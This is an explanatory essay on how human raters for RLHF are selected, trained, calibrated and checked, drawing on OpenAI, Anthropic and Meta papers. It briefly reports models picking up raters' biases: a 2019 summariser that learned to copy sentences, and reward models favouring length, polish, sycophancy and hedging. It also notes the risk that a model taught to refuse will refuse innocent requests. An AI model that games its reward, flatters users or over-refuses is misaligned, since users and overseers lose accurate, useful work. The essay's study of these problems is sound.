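# Training and qualifying human raters who judge language-model outputs

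## What raters do, and how their judgement is tested

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This makes it fluent but not especially useful as an assistant, so developers pay people, called raters, to judge its answers. The developers use those judgements to adjust the model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to check whether a new version improves on the old one. Some companies call raters annotators, labelers or AI trainers.

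Most rating is done by pairwise comparison, in which the rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that this format is used because people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. The format also suits prompts with no correct answer, such as a request for a poem about a goldfish. But many questions that people ask chatbots do have correct answers, and for these the comparison is only as reliable as the rater's ability to notice mistakes.

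### One prompt, from rating to trained model

Suppose the prompt is "Why is it hotter in summer than in winter?" Answer A has a heading and three tidy paragraphs, which explain that the Earth's orbit is an ellipse and that summer comes when the planet is nearest the Sun. Answer B explains in one plain sentence that the Earth's axis is tilted, so in summer your half of the planet gets more direct light and longer days. Only B is right. A rater can work that out without an astronomy textbook by asking why Australia has summer in December, but a rater in a hurry may well skip that check.

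Raters work from written instructions. Under Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample from a vendor (a company that recruits and manages raters for model developers), raters rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and then explain the ranking in writing, including any trade-offs. Because accuracy comes second, a rater could partly justify choosing A, which certainly looks like the more helpful answer. Instructions for real projects run to many pages, and Lambert notes that outsiders normally don't see them.

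Raters usually record their choice on a graded scale. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie, so that the rater must favour one answer. Anthropic used the eight-point scale in its early work. Almost all developers then discard the grade and keep only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Meta tried to preserve the strength of the preference when it trained Llama 2, but dropped the idea for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Data in this form doesn't show whether either answer is true. The chosen one is often just better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

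Next the developer fits a reward model, a model that predicts from raters' judgements how highly they would rate a new answer. The usual design, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, sets it out, takes a language model and adds an output layer that produces a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things by paired comparison. If the two answers have scores a and b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

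P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Add ten to both and every prediction stays the same, so there is no fixed zero above which an answer counts as acceptable, let alone true. Turned around, the formula gives the gap that matches a given share of votes:

a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose 100 raters see the summer question and 60 choose A, the polished wrong answer. Fitting the reward model to these votes gives A a score ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's. The fitting procedure minimises the average loss, where the loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. The average loss is 0.693 if the two scores are equal, 0.754 if B leads by 0.41, and 0.673, its minimum, if A leads by 0.41. A fitting procedure that works perfectly therefore gives the wrong answer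 the higher score.

If training has instead taught some of these raters to stop and think about Australia, perhaps only 40 of the 100 now choose A. With twenty raters changing their choice, the gap changes sign and becomes ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41.

Real datasets seldom hold a hundred votes on one pair of answers, and a reward model has to score answers to prompts that no rater saw. It does this by learning what chosen answers tend to have in common. If raters prefer polished answers to correct ones three times in five across thousands of prompts, the model will learn to score polish roughly 0.41 above correctness in general, including on questions about medicine or tax.

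In the last step the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The quantity to maximise is the average score minus a penalty:

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the size of the penalty for it. If a model starts out giving A and B equally often, the best trade-off puts the odds of A over B at 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β at 1, A appears 60% of the time, the same as the raters' split. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and A appears 98% of the time. Had the raters split 40–60, it would appear less than 2% of the time. A modest majority among raters can thus become near-certainty in the model, so the sign of the gap is a greater concern than its size. *Training language models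 to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI built InstructGPT, an adjusted version of its GPT-3 model, this way.

### Selection, training, calibration and gold questions

Four different activities go under the loose heading of rater quality, and it pays to keep them apart, because they change different things.

Selection changes who does the rating, mainly through a qualification test that candidates must pass before doing paid rating work. If half the applicants would catch the error in the summer answer 80% of the time and the other half only 40% of the time, the whole pool would catch it 60% of the time. A test that admitted only the stronger half would raise that rate to 80% without improving any individual rater's skill.

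Rater training is meant to improve people's judgement through instruction, worked examples, practice and feedback. Developers can measure its effect by testing the same raters before and after training or, better, by training a random half of them and comparing the two halves. A developer who screens applicants, trains those who pass and then finds that they rate well cannot tell whether the screening or the training was responsible.

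Calibration gets raters to apply the same standard by comparing their ratings with one another or with reference answers. Lambert describes a typical smaller purchase, worth around half a million dollars, in which the vendor delivers comparisons weekly over six weeks. The first weeks go to calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Calibration can also spread one rater's preference to the whole group. If five raters discuss the summer question and the most confident of them likes A, the group may well settle on A and choose it consistently from then on.

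To monitor raters while they work, the vendor mixes a few gold questions into the ordinary queue and scores each rater on them. A gold question is an item whose correct rating was fixed in advance. A handful is enough to catch someone who clicks at random, since a guesser gets five pairwise gold questions right only one time in 32. Distinguishing a good rater from a middling one takes far more, because a rater whose true accuracy is 80% will get between 13 and 19 questions right on a set of 20 about 95% of the time.

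A gold score can measure a rater's accuracy or how well they follow a style guide, depending on who wrote the answer key and why they chose each answer. Accuracy is how often a rater's judgement matches a correct answer that somebody established independently. If the key for the summer question is B because someone checked the astronomy, the score measures accuracy. If a project manager marked A as correct because it follows the style guide on headings and completeness, the score measures how well the rater follows the guide. The number alone doesn't show which kind of key was used.

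### Measuring agreement

A reliable answer key takes expert time, so projects often report agreement instead, which is how often raters give the same judgement. The simplest measure is a raw percentage, which can be badly misleading. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement statistics by Artstein and Poesio, gives the example of two people sorting sentences into two categories, one of which covers 95% of the cases. If both sorted at random in those proportions, they would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

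Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed beyond chance and divides it by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of answers and give the same verdict on 80. Each picks the answer shown first 70% of the time, so both choose the first answer on 60 pairs and the second on 20. If they chose at random at the same rate, they would both pick the first answer on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and the second on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

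If the same two raters did not tend to favour the first position, chance agreement would be 0.50 and the same 80 matches would give a kappa of 0.60. Computational linguists have often treated 0.67 as the minimum for acceptable data, although Artstein and Poesio report a long debate about where to set the threshold.

Cohen's kappa in its original form compares two raters. For larger groups the usual choice is Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. On the eight-point scale, for instance, one can weight each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so that a 1 against a 2 counts as 1 and a 1 against an 8 counts as 49. A different weighting gives a different alpha for the same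 ratings, which makes the figures hard to compare between projects.

### Raters who agree and are wrong

Artstein and Poesio point out that good agreement "cannot ensure validity", since two observers can share a prejudice and both be mistaken. Correcting for chance doesn't solve this problem, because it removes only the matches that random guessing would produce.

Two raters can agree on almost every pair of answers and still be less accurate than two who often disagree. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs, each with one right answer and one wrong one, in shuffled order. The right answer is better formatted in 60 pairs, and the wrong answer is better formatted in the other 40. Two raters choose by formatting, and each slips twice, once in each group, on different pairs from the other. They disagree on only four pairs, but each is right on only 60. Two other raters check the facts and make mistakes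 on 15% of pairs, independently of each other. Each is right on 85 pairs, though they would be expected to disagree on about a quarter of the 100.

| Pair of raters | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the formatting | 96% | 0.92 | 60% |
| Both check the facts | about 75% | 0.49 | 85% |

A vendor that hires and keeps raters based on how often they agree will keep the two who follow the formatting. Adding more raters who follow the formatting does not help either. A majority vote among three fact-checkers of this quality is right about 94% of the time, because their separate mistakes tend to cancel, but a vote among three people who follow the same cue is still right only around 60% of the time.

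When two raters disagree on a pair with one right answer, one of them is wrong, so low agreement limits how accurate they can be on average. Raters who agree on 80% of such pairs can average at most 90% accuracy, but their average could be as low as 10%, because they could both be wrong on every pair where they agree.

Lambert lists formatting among the biases that pass from raters' choices into finished models, along with length, the opening words of an answer, and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe. He adds that many of these biases fall outside the criteria people think to write into the instructions. Fitting a reward model will not expose them, because the usual test is how often the model predicts the raters' choices. A cue that raters follow consistently is easy to predict, so the model will score well.

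Preparation could change either of the last two columns in that table. Practice in asking why Australia has its summer in December ought to raise accuracy. Drilling raters on a long style guide until they all apply it the same way ought to raise agreement, but it may leave accuracy unchanged, or lower it if the features the guide favours tend to accompany confident mistakes. Any programme for preparing raters should therefore be tested to see whether it raises accuracy or only agreement. The test requires items whose correct answers were established without asking the raters, and two comparable groups to judge them, one with the preparation and one without.

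## OpenAI's coached raters and Anthropic's lightly instructed ones, 2020–2022

In 2019 OpenAI paid raters to teach a language model to summarise, but the model learned to copy. The researchers put much of the blame on how they had collected the ratings. Over the next three years OpenAI worked much more closely with its raters, coaching them in 2020 and then, for InstructGPT, testing applicants as well. Anthropic, by contrast, mostly left its raters to use their own judgement in 2022. Both companies published a good deal about how they worked with raters on these projects, but they mostly measured whether raters agreed with the developer or with one another.

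### The summariser that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, either in a happy mood or with vivid physical detail. The other two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. For each prompt, a rater picked the best of four outputs.

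The researchers dealt with a vendor, Scale AI, rather than directly with the raters. They sent it about 100 comparisons they had made themselves and a few lines of instructions. Under the instructions for Reddit posts, a good summary was useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted raters, who then judged a large number of items. It used the items on which several of them agreed as gold questions, which it mixed into the work of a larger pool of freelancers, and dropped the freelancers who did badly on them.

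The answer key therefore recorded mostly what Scale's trusted raters agreed on, and only now and then what the researchers thought. The gap showed when two researchers sat down afterwards and judged 100 of the same items for each of two tasks. On Reddit summaries they picked the same output as each other 61% of the time, where random choice would give 25%. A researcher and a rater matched only 38% of the time according to the paper's appendix, or 46% according to its main text. (The appendix lists 46% as the rate between two raters.)

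After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time with news articles. For 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, raters preferred its output to a summary written by a person. But they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's output, choosing them for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

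The raters' preference for copied sentences did favour accurate summaries. Scale's raters had instructions to penalise invented information but none about copying, and copying whole sentences is the safest way to avoid inventing anything. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset for unsupported statements. The copying model produced 26 summaries of Reddit posts and 29 of news articles without any, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Raters who rewarded copying therefore got accurate summaries that lacked most of what makes a summary useful.

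Ziegler and colleagues doubted that the instructions were the only cause, because raters also preferred copied text to decent human summaries. They suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying because it was quick. This was hard to catch because their system fed ratings into the reward model almost as soon as they arrived. By the time Scale had identified a poor rater, some of that person's choices had already shaped the model. Testing the finished model on the same pool of raters couldn't expose the problem either, because the model had been trained on their preferences.

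They also proposed having raters describe what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing among four. When each summary has its own fault, choosing one forces a rater to decide which fault matters most, and honest people will differ. If a rater describes a fault, a colleague who would have complained about something else may still accept that it is real. This change would have brought the work closer to finding errors, but OpenAI's next project kept the comparisons and changed how it treated the people making them.

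### Coaching raters to match the researchers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit posts with an overlapping team and larger models. They said they wanted summaries that were good "according to our judgments", and that they hired other people only because they had too little time to make all the comparisons themselves.

OpenAI's researchers started by comparing many summaries themselves. Then they hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and wrote the instructions with those discussions in mind. They recruited the larger team through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. New raters went through a paid training round on a shared set of items, and for some items they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who reached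 a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers. It paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which reduced the incentive to rush, although the speed requirement presumably still encouraged it a little.

Raters began the work itself by reading each summary before they saw the original post and writing down what they took it to mean. This helped them notice ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. For example, if a summary reads "Told my sister I slept with her ex, she's moving out, what do I do?", a newcomer has to guess who lives with whom. Raters then read the post and recorded on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

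The researchers kept coaching raters after the training round. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom and show raters the disputed cases. They ran a chat room and office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with raters over video calls. They also fired the lowest performers.

The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in descending order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. A rater following that order could forgive a small error in a summary that captured the post well and read clearly. The rule was much stricter in a separate exercise where raters scored only accuracy, from 1 to 7, and any detail in the summary that was not in the post, however small, limited the score to 5.

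Raters agreed with the researchers much more than in 2019. The percentages in the two papers aren't directly comparable, because the earlier raters chose among four summaries and the later ones between two. The figures in brackets correct for this as kappa does, taking chance agreement to be the rate expected from random choice.

| Reddit summaries | Random choice | Two researchers | Rater and researcher |
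|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four | 25% | 61% (0.48) | 38–46% (0.17–0.28) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two | 50% | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) |

In 2020, raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The four-point difference in the raters' favour is within the margin of error. Stiennon and colleagues measured both agreement rates on one subset of the data. Across the comparisons used to train the reward model, they estimate that raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time.

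The improvement can't all be attributed to the coaching. OpenAI also removed weak raters, collected ratings in batches that left time for checking, and restricted the summaries to a narrow range of lengths, and it had no uncoached group of raters for comparison. One result suggests that the last few points of agreement mattered little. When the researchers dropped the raters who agreed with them less, the reward model didn't get better, and discarding low-confidence ratings made it slightly worse. More ratings helped more than cleaner ones, at least once the weakest raters had been removed.

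The researchers' own figures show why agreement is an unreliable goal. Two researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, and on about 95% of comparisons they had discussed with each other. The higher figure could mean that discussion corrected mistakes or only that it spread one person's preference.

Stiennon and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean how often a rater picked the summary that a researcher preferred. Their closest test against an independent answer was of the reward model. They took human-written summaries and swapped the roles of the people in them, so that, for example, the person who left became the one left behind. Their larger reward model preferred the original to the altered version 97.2% of the time. The model had learned its scoring from raters' choices, so those choices probably contained information about who did what, although the underlying language model may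 have supplied part of the skill. This kind of error was also easy for raters to catch, because they could check a summary against the post.

OpenAI's researchers also found a bias toward longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the advantage that their best model had over the same model without human feedback. But the bias came more from the reward model than from the raters. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. So a reward model can exaggerate its raters' preference for length, and better coaching would not have fixed that.

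All this took thousands of hours of raters' time and a great deal of the researchers' time. Stiennon and colleagues thought this approach suited summarization, where it is fairly clear what good work looks like. They warned against treating researchers' choices as the gold standard in tasks where reasonable people disagree about how a model should behave.

### Forty raters for InstructGPT

The prompts for InstructGPT, the model described by Ouyang and colleagues, came mostly from OpenAI's customers, who wanted stories, baby names, marketing copy, or answers to their own questions. Some prompts were violent, sexual or political. OpenAI wanted raters who would notice potentially harmful answers and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, so it gave applicants from Upwork and Scale a four-part test.

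- **Flagging sensitive text.** Applicants marked prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers had marked the same items and measured how often the two agreed.
- **Ranking answers.** Applicants ranked several answers to a customer's prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the result with their own ranking.
- **Writing answers.** Applicants wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7 and took the average.
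- **Judging their own range.** Applicants said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, and this was a way to put together a team with broad coverage.

Ouyang and colleagues used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing. The last part of the test had no obvious right answers, so they made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results. They hired about 40 people.

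A pass mark of 75% on ranking was demanding, since OpenAI's own researchers had agreed with one another only 73% of the time on pairs of summaries two years earlier. Some candidates must have passed or failed by luck, or because of how closely they shared the researchers' taste. Some of the ranked answers presumably contained mistakes, but the test did not separately score whether an applicant could find a false statement, so someone who picked the polished explanation of summer in the earlier example could still do well overall.

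After hiring the raters, the researchers trained them on the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a chat room. They kept the team small so that they could talk to everyone. To save money, they had only one rater judge most comparisons, so they couldn't tell which of those a second rater would have decided differently.

Members of the screened team agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, and kept its ratings out of the training data. Its members agreed 77.3% of the time. The gap is larger than the reported margins of error, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if the test selected for consistent raters. But the test mainly measured sensitivity to harmful content, and people who notice more may well disagree more.

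Both figures measure agreement within a group, so they can't show whether a screened rater and an unscreened one would choose the same answer. Screened and unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate, which indirectly suggests they had similar tastes. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small difference is some reassurance that the 40 raters' individual quirks had little effect, but the experiment can't detect mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

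### Helpfulness in training, truth in the final evaluation

OpenAI told raters producing training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say were what they really cared about. They had put helpfulness first in training because the reverse order would have required them to decide when a model should refuse a request. That decision depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests.

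The order of priorities used in training let raters justify choosing the polished wrong answer about summer, as Mercor's sample guidelines did. The order used in evaluation let a more helpful answer win only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as medicine or law. But the reward model learned from the training data, so the stricter evaluation standard came too late to influence it.

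Even so, InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarization, where answers should use only the supplied text, raters found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT also gave true and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, which includes many questions chosen because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong. These results suggest that helpfulness-first rating didn't make the models less truthful overall, but they don't measure how many errors the raters missed.

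OpenAI told raters to reward answers that were honest about uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this taught the model to hedge. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed the size, weight and density of the cannonball among the unpredictable factors. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that there was no clear answer and then described what "some experts believe". The researchers chose these examples to illustrate faults, and they attributed the sock answer partly to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. Still, the pumpkin answer shows how an instruction to reward honesty can lead raters to reward a cautious tone, since cautious phrases are easy to recognise and a rater can reward them without asking whether there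 is anything to be uncertain about.

### Anthropic leaves the judgement to its raters

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had worked on the 2019 summariser at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper, so Anthropic knew what can go wrong when raters are left alone. Bai and colleagues gave two reasons for their choice. They were testing a training method and didn't want to prescribe what the words should mean. They also expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules.

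Anthropic's set-up reduced the need for instructions like OpenAI's. Raters held their own conversations with the model, asking for help with writing, questions or plans, and chose between two possible replies at each step. They knew what they had wanted, whereas InstructGPT's raters mostly had to guess a customer's intentions. But people may prefer the reply that agrees with them. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers.

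Anthropic also split the rating work into two tasks. In one, raters picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Raters therefore didn't have to weigh helpfulness against harm, a trade-off that OpenAI's instructions covered at length. The trade-off instead arose in the reward model, which did much worse than chance on one kind of rating when trained mainly on the other. The researchers dealt with this by training on a mixture of both.

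Anthropic's raters had no separate task for honesty. Bai and colleagues thought other methods might teach it more efficiently, since many sources of truth don't depend on human judgement. I think this is the most sensible part of their case for light instruction, but it also shows the limits of that approach. If raters decide what "helpful" means, a rater who disagrees with the researchers isn't necessarily wrong. But whether the Earth is closer to the Sun in July is a question of fact, and freedom of interpretation doesn't help raters answer it.

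The evidence that light instruction worked is of mixed value. Anthropic had earlier written a set of comparisons to test whether a model could recognise helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reward models trained on the raters' choices did far better on this test than ordinary language models, and Bai and colleagues took this as confirmation that the raters had taught the desired lessons. The result shows that lightly instructed raters, as a group, came close to what Anthropic wanted, so it again measures agreement with the developer.

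The adjusted models also did better on TruthfulQA, but only the larger ones, and the gain grew with size. Since large and small models learned from the same ratings, much of the gain probably came from knowledge the larger models already had.

Raters also compared replies from Anthropic's model with good replies the company had hired professional writers to compose, and preferred the model's about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues caution that this result may not carry over to real tasks. The 2019 raters had also preferred a model to human writers, by a much wider margin, which is how OpenAI's researchers realised that something was wrong.

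Later in 2022, for *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic trained its starting models on human ratings of helpfulness alone and used feedback from an AI system for harmlessness. It kept human ratings of harmlessness for comparison.

### What outsiders can learn about practice since

None of these projects tested the effect of instruction length by giving the same prompts to one group of raters with a long guide and another with a short one. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect the ratings and the resulting model. Companies seem to have settled on long instructions anyway, and Lambert gives OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT as the popular example. Entrance tests for raters also became more common, and Meta used them for Llama 2.

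Outsiders can't easily judge how well these practices work now. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many new teams avoid the expense of collecting human data by using AI feedback or a ready-made reward model, and he says the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

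The old agreement rates are also a poor guide for projects today. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters and researchers agreed about 85% of the time in the best case, when a proficient rater compared a rough machine summary with a human one, and about 65% of the time when the least proficient raters compared two summaries from the same adjusted model. Lambert explains that developers now try to collect comparisons between answers from the model they are training, or its close relatives, because those ratings are the most useful. Today's raters therefore make comparisons more like the harder case, where both answers are fluent and similar, and any error that separates them is less likely to be obvious.

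## Entrance tests with pass marks: Llama 2 and a 47-language study

As comparisons get harder, developers have more reason to test people before paying them to rate. Meta has published two detailed accounts of such tests. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists the four tests that applicants had to pass before working on the Llama 2 chat models. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes a training course and exam for people who graded answers in 47 language varieties, including Nepali and Australian English. Both teams set firm pass marks, but Meta's staff supplied most of the answer keys, so a high score mainly showed that a candidate judged answers the way Meta did.

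### Four tests for Llama 2

Meta needed people to write example answers for Llama 2 to imitate and to compare pairs of the model's replies. For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, read two replies from different versions of the model, chose one, and recorded whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta gave raters separate instructions for helpfulness and safety, and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

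The first test took 50 minutes and had timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Applicants needed 90% on the first section, presumably grammar, to continue to the other two, where they needed an average score of 4.

The second test had 42 questions. Some tested whether applicants agreed with Meta's guidelines on sensitive topics, and in others applicants ranked answers. Applicants also wrote two answers, which Meta's staff scored by hand. To pass, they had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on the two they wrote.

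The third test was the most like actual rating work. Applicants answered 31 questions in which they graded single answers and ranked different answers to the same prompt. Members of Meta's team had already answered the same questions, and applicants had to match the team's preferences on at least 27 of them (87%) to pass.

In the fourth test, applicants wrote answers to at least six of 18 prompts. Meta's staff judged whether each answer was good enough to use, and passed applicants whose average score was above 4.

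Three of the four tests included writing, which makes sense for people who might write examples for the model. But writing well is a different skill from spotting someone else's mistake, and an applicant could produce a well-written paragraph about the seasons while being wrong about what causes them.

Meta's later checks had a similar gap. A team of content managers reviewed the written examples and approved those that fitted the conversation, followed the prompt's instructions, contained no writing errors and avoided a list of harmful subjects. Meta had told its raters to write truthful answers, but truth was not one of the four conditions, so an answer that wrongly said summer happens because the Earth is closer to the Sun could have met them all.

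Touvron and colleagues also measured how well raters agreed when they compared the finished model with its competitors. Three people independently judged each comparison on a seven-point scale, using about 4,000 prompts. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance as kappa does and gives partial credit for ratings that nearly match. It was lowest when the two models were about equally good. The researchers point out that low agreement is normal for something as subjective as overall helpfulness, which is reasonable, but that subjectivity also makes the figure a poor guide to whether raters caught errors. The prompts also included no coding or reasoning questions, which often have checkable answers.

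### A course and an exam for raters in 47 languages

Whitehouse and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model's answers read as if a native speaker had written them. They split this into four qualities:

- fluency;
- tone, which covers whether an answer is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair;
- localized tone, or how well the answer fits local expressions and customs;
- localized factuality, or whether it is true, complete and grounded in local knowledge.

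Raters saw two answers to each prompt and graded each answer from 1 to 5. At least three people graded every pair, and the dataset has 81,014 ratings of 6,423 pairs.

A vendor supplied most of the raters. Where possible, it recruited them from places where people commonly speak the language. It also verified their identity and location and required them to pass a fluency certification. Meta also hired its own expert rater for each of 43 languages, after a 30-minute interview with a language specialist.

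The experts received the written guidelines in advance, then attended live sessions in which the researchers went through them and explained the work. Recordings were available afterwards. The experts then took a practice test for each of the four qualities, using English examples the researchers had already graded. The pass mark was 80%, and anyone who scored lower repeated the training.

Vendor staff received a video walkthrough of the task, documents clarifying the guidelines, and practice quizzes. They had to pass the vendor's own quizzes on the guidelines before taking the same tests as the experts. Meta also wrote them a qualification quiz that combined true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about the guidelines with some sample ratings.

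Once the work began, experts could attend two or three live question sessions a week and vendor staff one, and both groups could submit difficult cases to a shared log. Meta used the experts' grades as gold answers and compared the vendor's grades with them to find serious errors and blind spots. This is a sensible way to catch careless work, but the experts had spent more time with the researchers than the vendor staff had, so their grades probably reflected the researchers' views as well as the facts.

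### How closely the raters agreed

Whitehouse and colleagues report an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, well above the customary minimum of 0.67, with little variation between the four qualities. Agreement was lower in an earlier pilot, in which the researchers rated answers in five languages they spoke and struggled to agree about localized tone. Before starting the main project, they rewrote the prompts, made the guidelines more concrete and built a better rating tool.

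The table shows how often two ratings of the same answer were no more than one grade apart.

| Quality | Pilot, 5 languages | Main project, 47 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 76% | 82% |
| Tone | 70% | 77% |
| Localized tone | 75% | 82% |
| Localized factuality | 78% | 78% |

Agreement rose by six or seven points on the three qualities that depend most on style, but did not rise on factuality. I wouldn't put too much weight on this, because the languages, prompts and raters all changed between the two rounds. But we would expect this pattern if clearer guidelines helped raters agree about style without teaching them more local facts. The figures are also less impressive than they look, because two people choosing grades at random would be within one grade of each other 52% of the time.

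Alpha can be generous too. Suppose one rater uses the grades 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often, and another always gives one grade less. They never give the same grade. If alpha weights disagreements by the square of the distance, the average observed disagreement is 1. Two grades drawn at random from all those the pair gave would differ by an average of 3 on the same measure, so

alpha = 1 − 1/3 = 0.67

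Something like this seems to have happened when Whitehouse and colleagues used language models as judges. When OpenAI's o3 graded answers one at a time for localized factuality, it matched the human grade on only 14% of them, worse than picking one of the five grades at random. Its alpha was still 0.66. So a high alpha in this study probably means that raters put answers in roughly the same order, not that they gave the same grades.

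Some evidence suggests that the factuality grades reflected real knowledge. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reproduce the raters' grades. Its score for picking the right grade, on a 100-point scale, rose by three to six points for fluency, tone and localized tone, but fell by two for factuality. If raters had judged factuality by formatting and confident phrasing, the model should have been able to learn those cues. Its failure suggests that the grades depended on facts that weren't in the answers, though inconsistent grading could also explain it.

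One published example is less reassuring. The prompt, in Swedish, asks what kind of food a stand in Helsingborg known for its "nattmat" (night food) would serve, and what its cultural or historical significance is. One answer connects the food to dockers, factory workers and sailors who ate late, but says only that the stand "may" have roots in that tradition. The other suggests pizza and fast food and says night food has no specific history in Helsingborg. The first got a 5 and the second a 3. The history in the first answer may be real, but its score doesn't show whether anyone checked. The rubric makes checking easy to overlook, since its short label for a grade of 4 is "Sounds accurate and relevant".

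### Test questions with a checkable answer, and questions of taste

In principle, each item in these tests either has an answer that someone could check independently or measures how closely the candidate's taste matches the developer's.

| Test item | Who or what settles the answer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2: grammar | The rules of the language | Checkable |
| Llama 2: reading comprehension | The passage | Checkable |
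| Llama 2: writing style and written answers | Scores from Meta's staff | Taste |
| Llama 2: sensitive topics | Meta's guidelines | Taste |
| Llama 2: grading and ranking answers | The preferences of Meta's team | Mostly taste |
| MENLO: language certification and interview | The language, as an examiner hears it | Mostly checkable |
| MENLO: questions about the guidelines | The text of the guidelines | Checkable |
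| MENLO: sample grades for fluency, tone and localized tone | The researchers' grades | Mostly taste |
| MENLO: sample grades for localized factuality | The researchers' grades, based partly on facts | Partly checkable |

A candidate can look up the right answer to a question about the guidelines, but they learn only what Meta wants, and Meta could have chosen differently.

This invented test item has a checkable answer. The prompt is "My night train leaves at 22:40 and takes 3 hours 35 minutes. When do I arrive?" Answer A gives 02:15, which is correct. Answer B sets out the calculation in numbered steps and wishes the user a pleasant journey, but it gives 01:15 because it counts three hours after 22:40 as 00:40 instead of 01:40. Any candidate can work this out and, if the answer key lists B, prove that the key is wrong.

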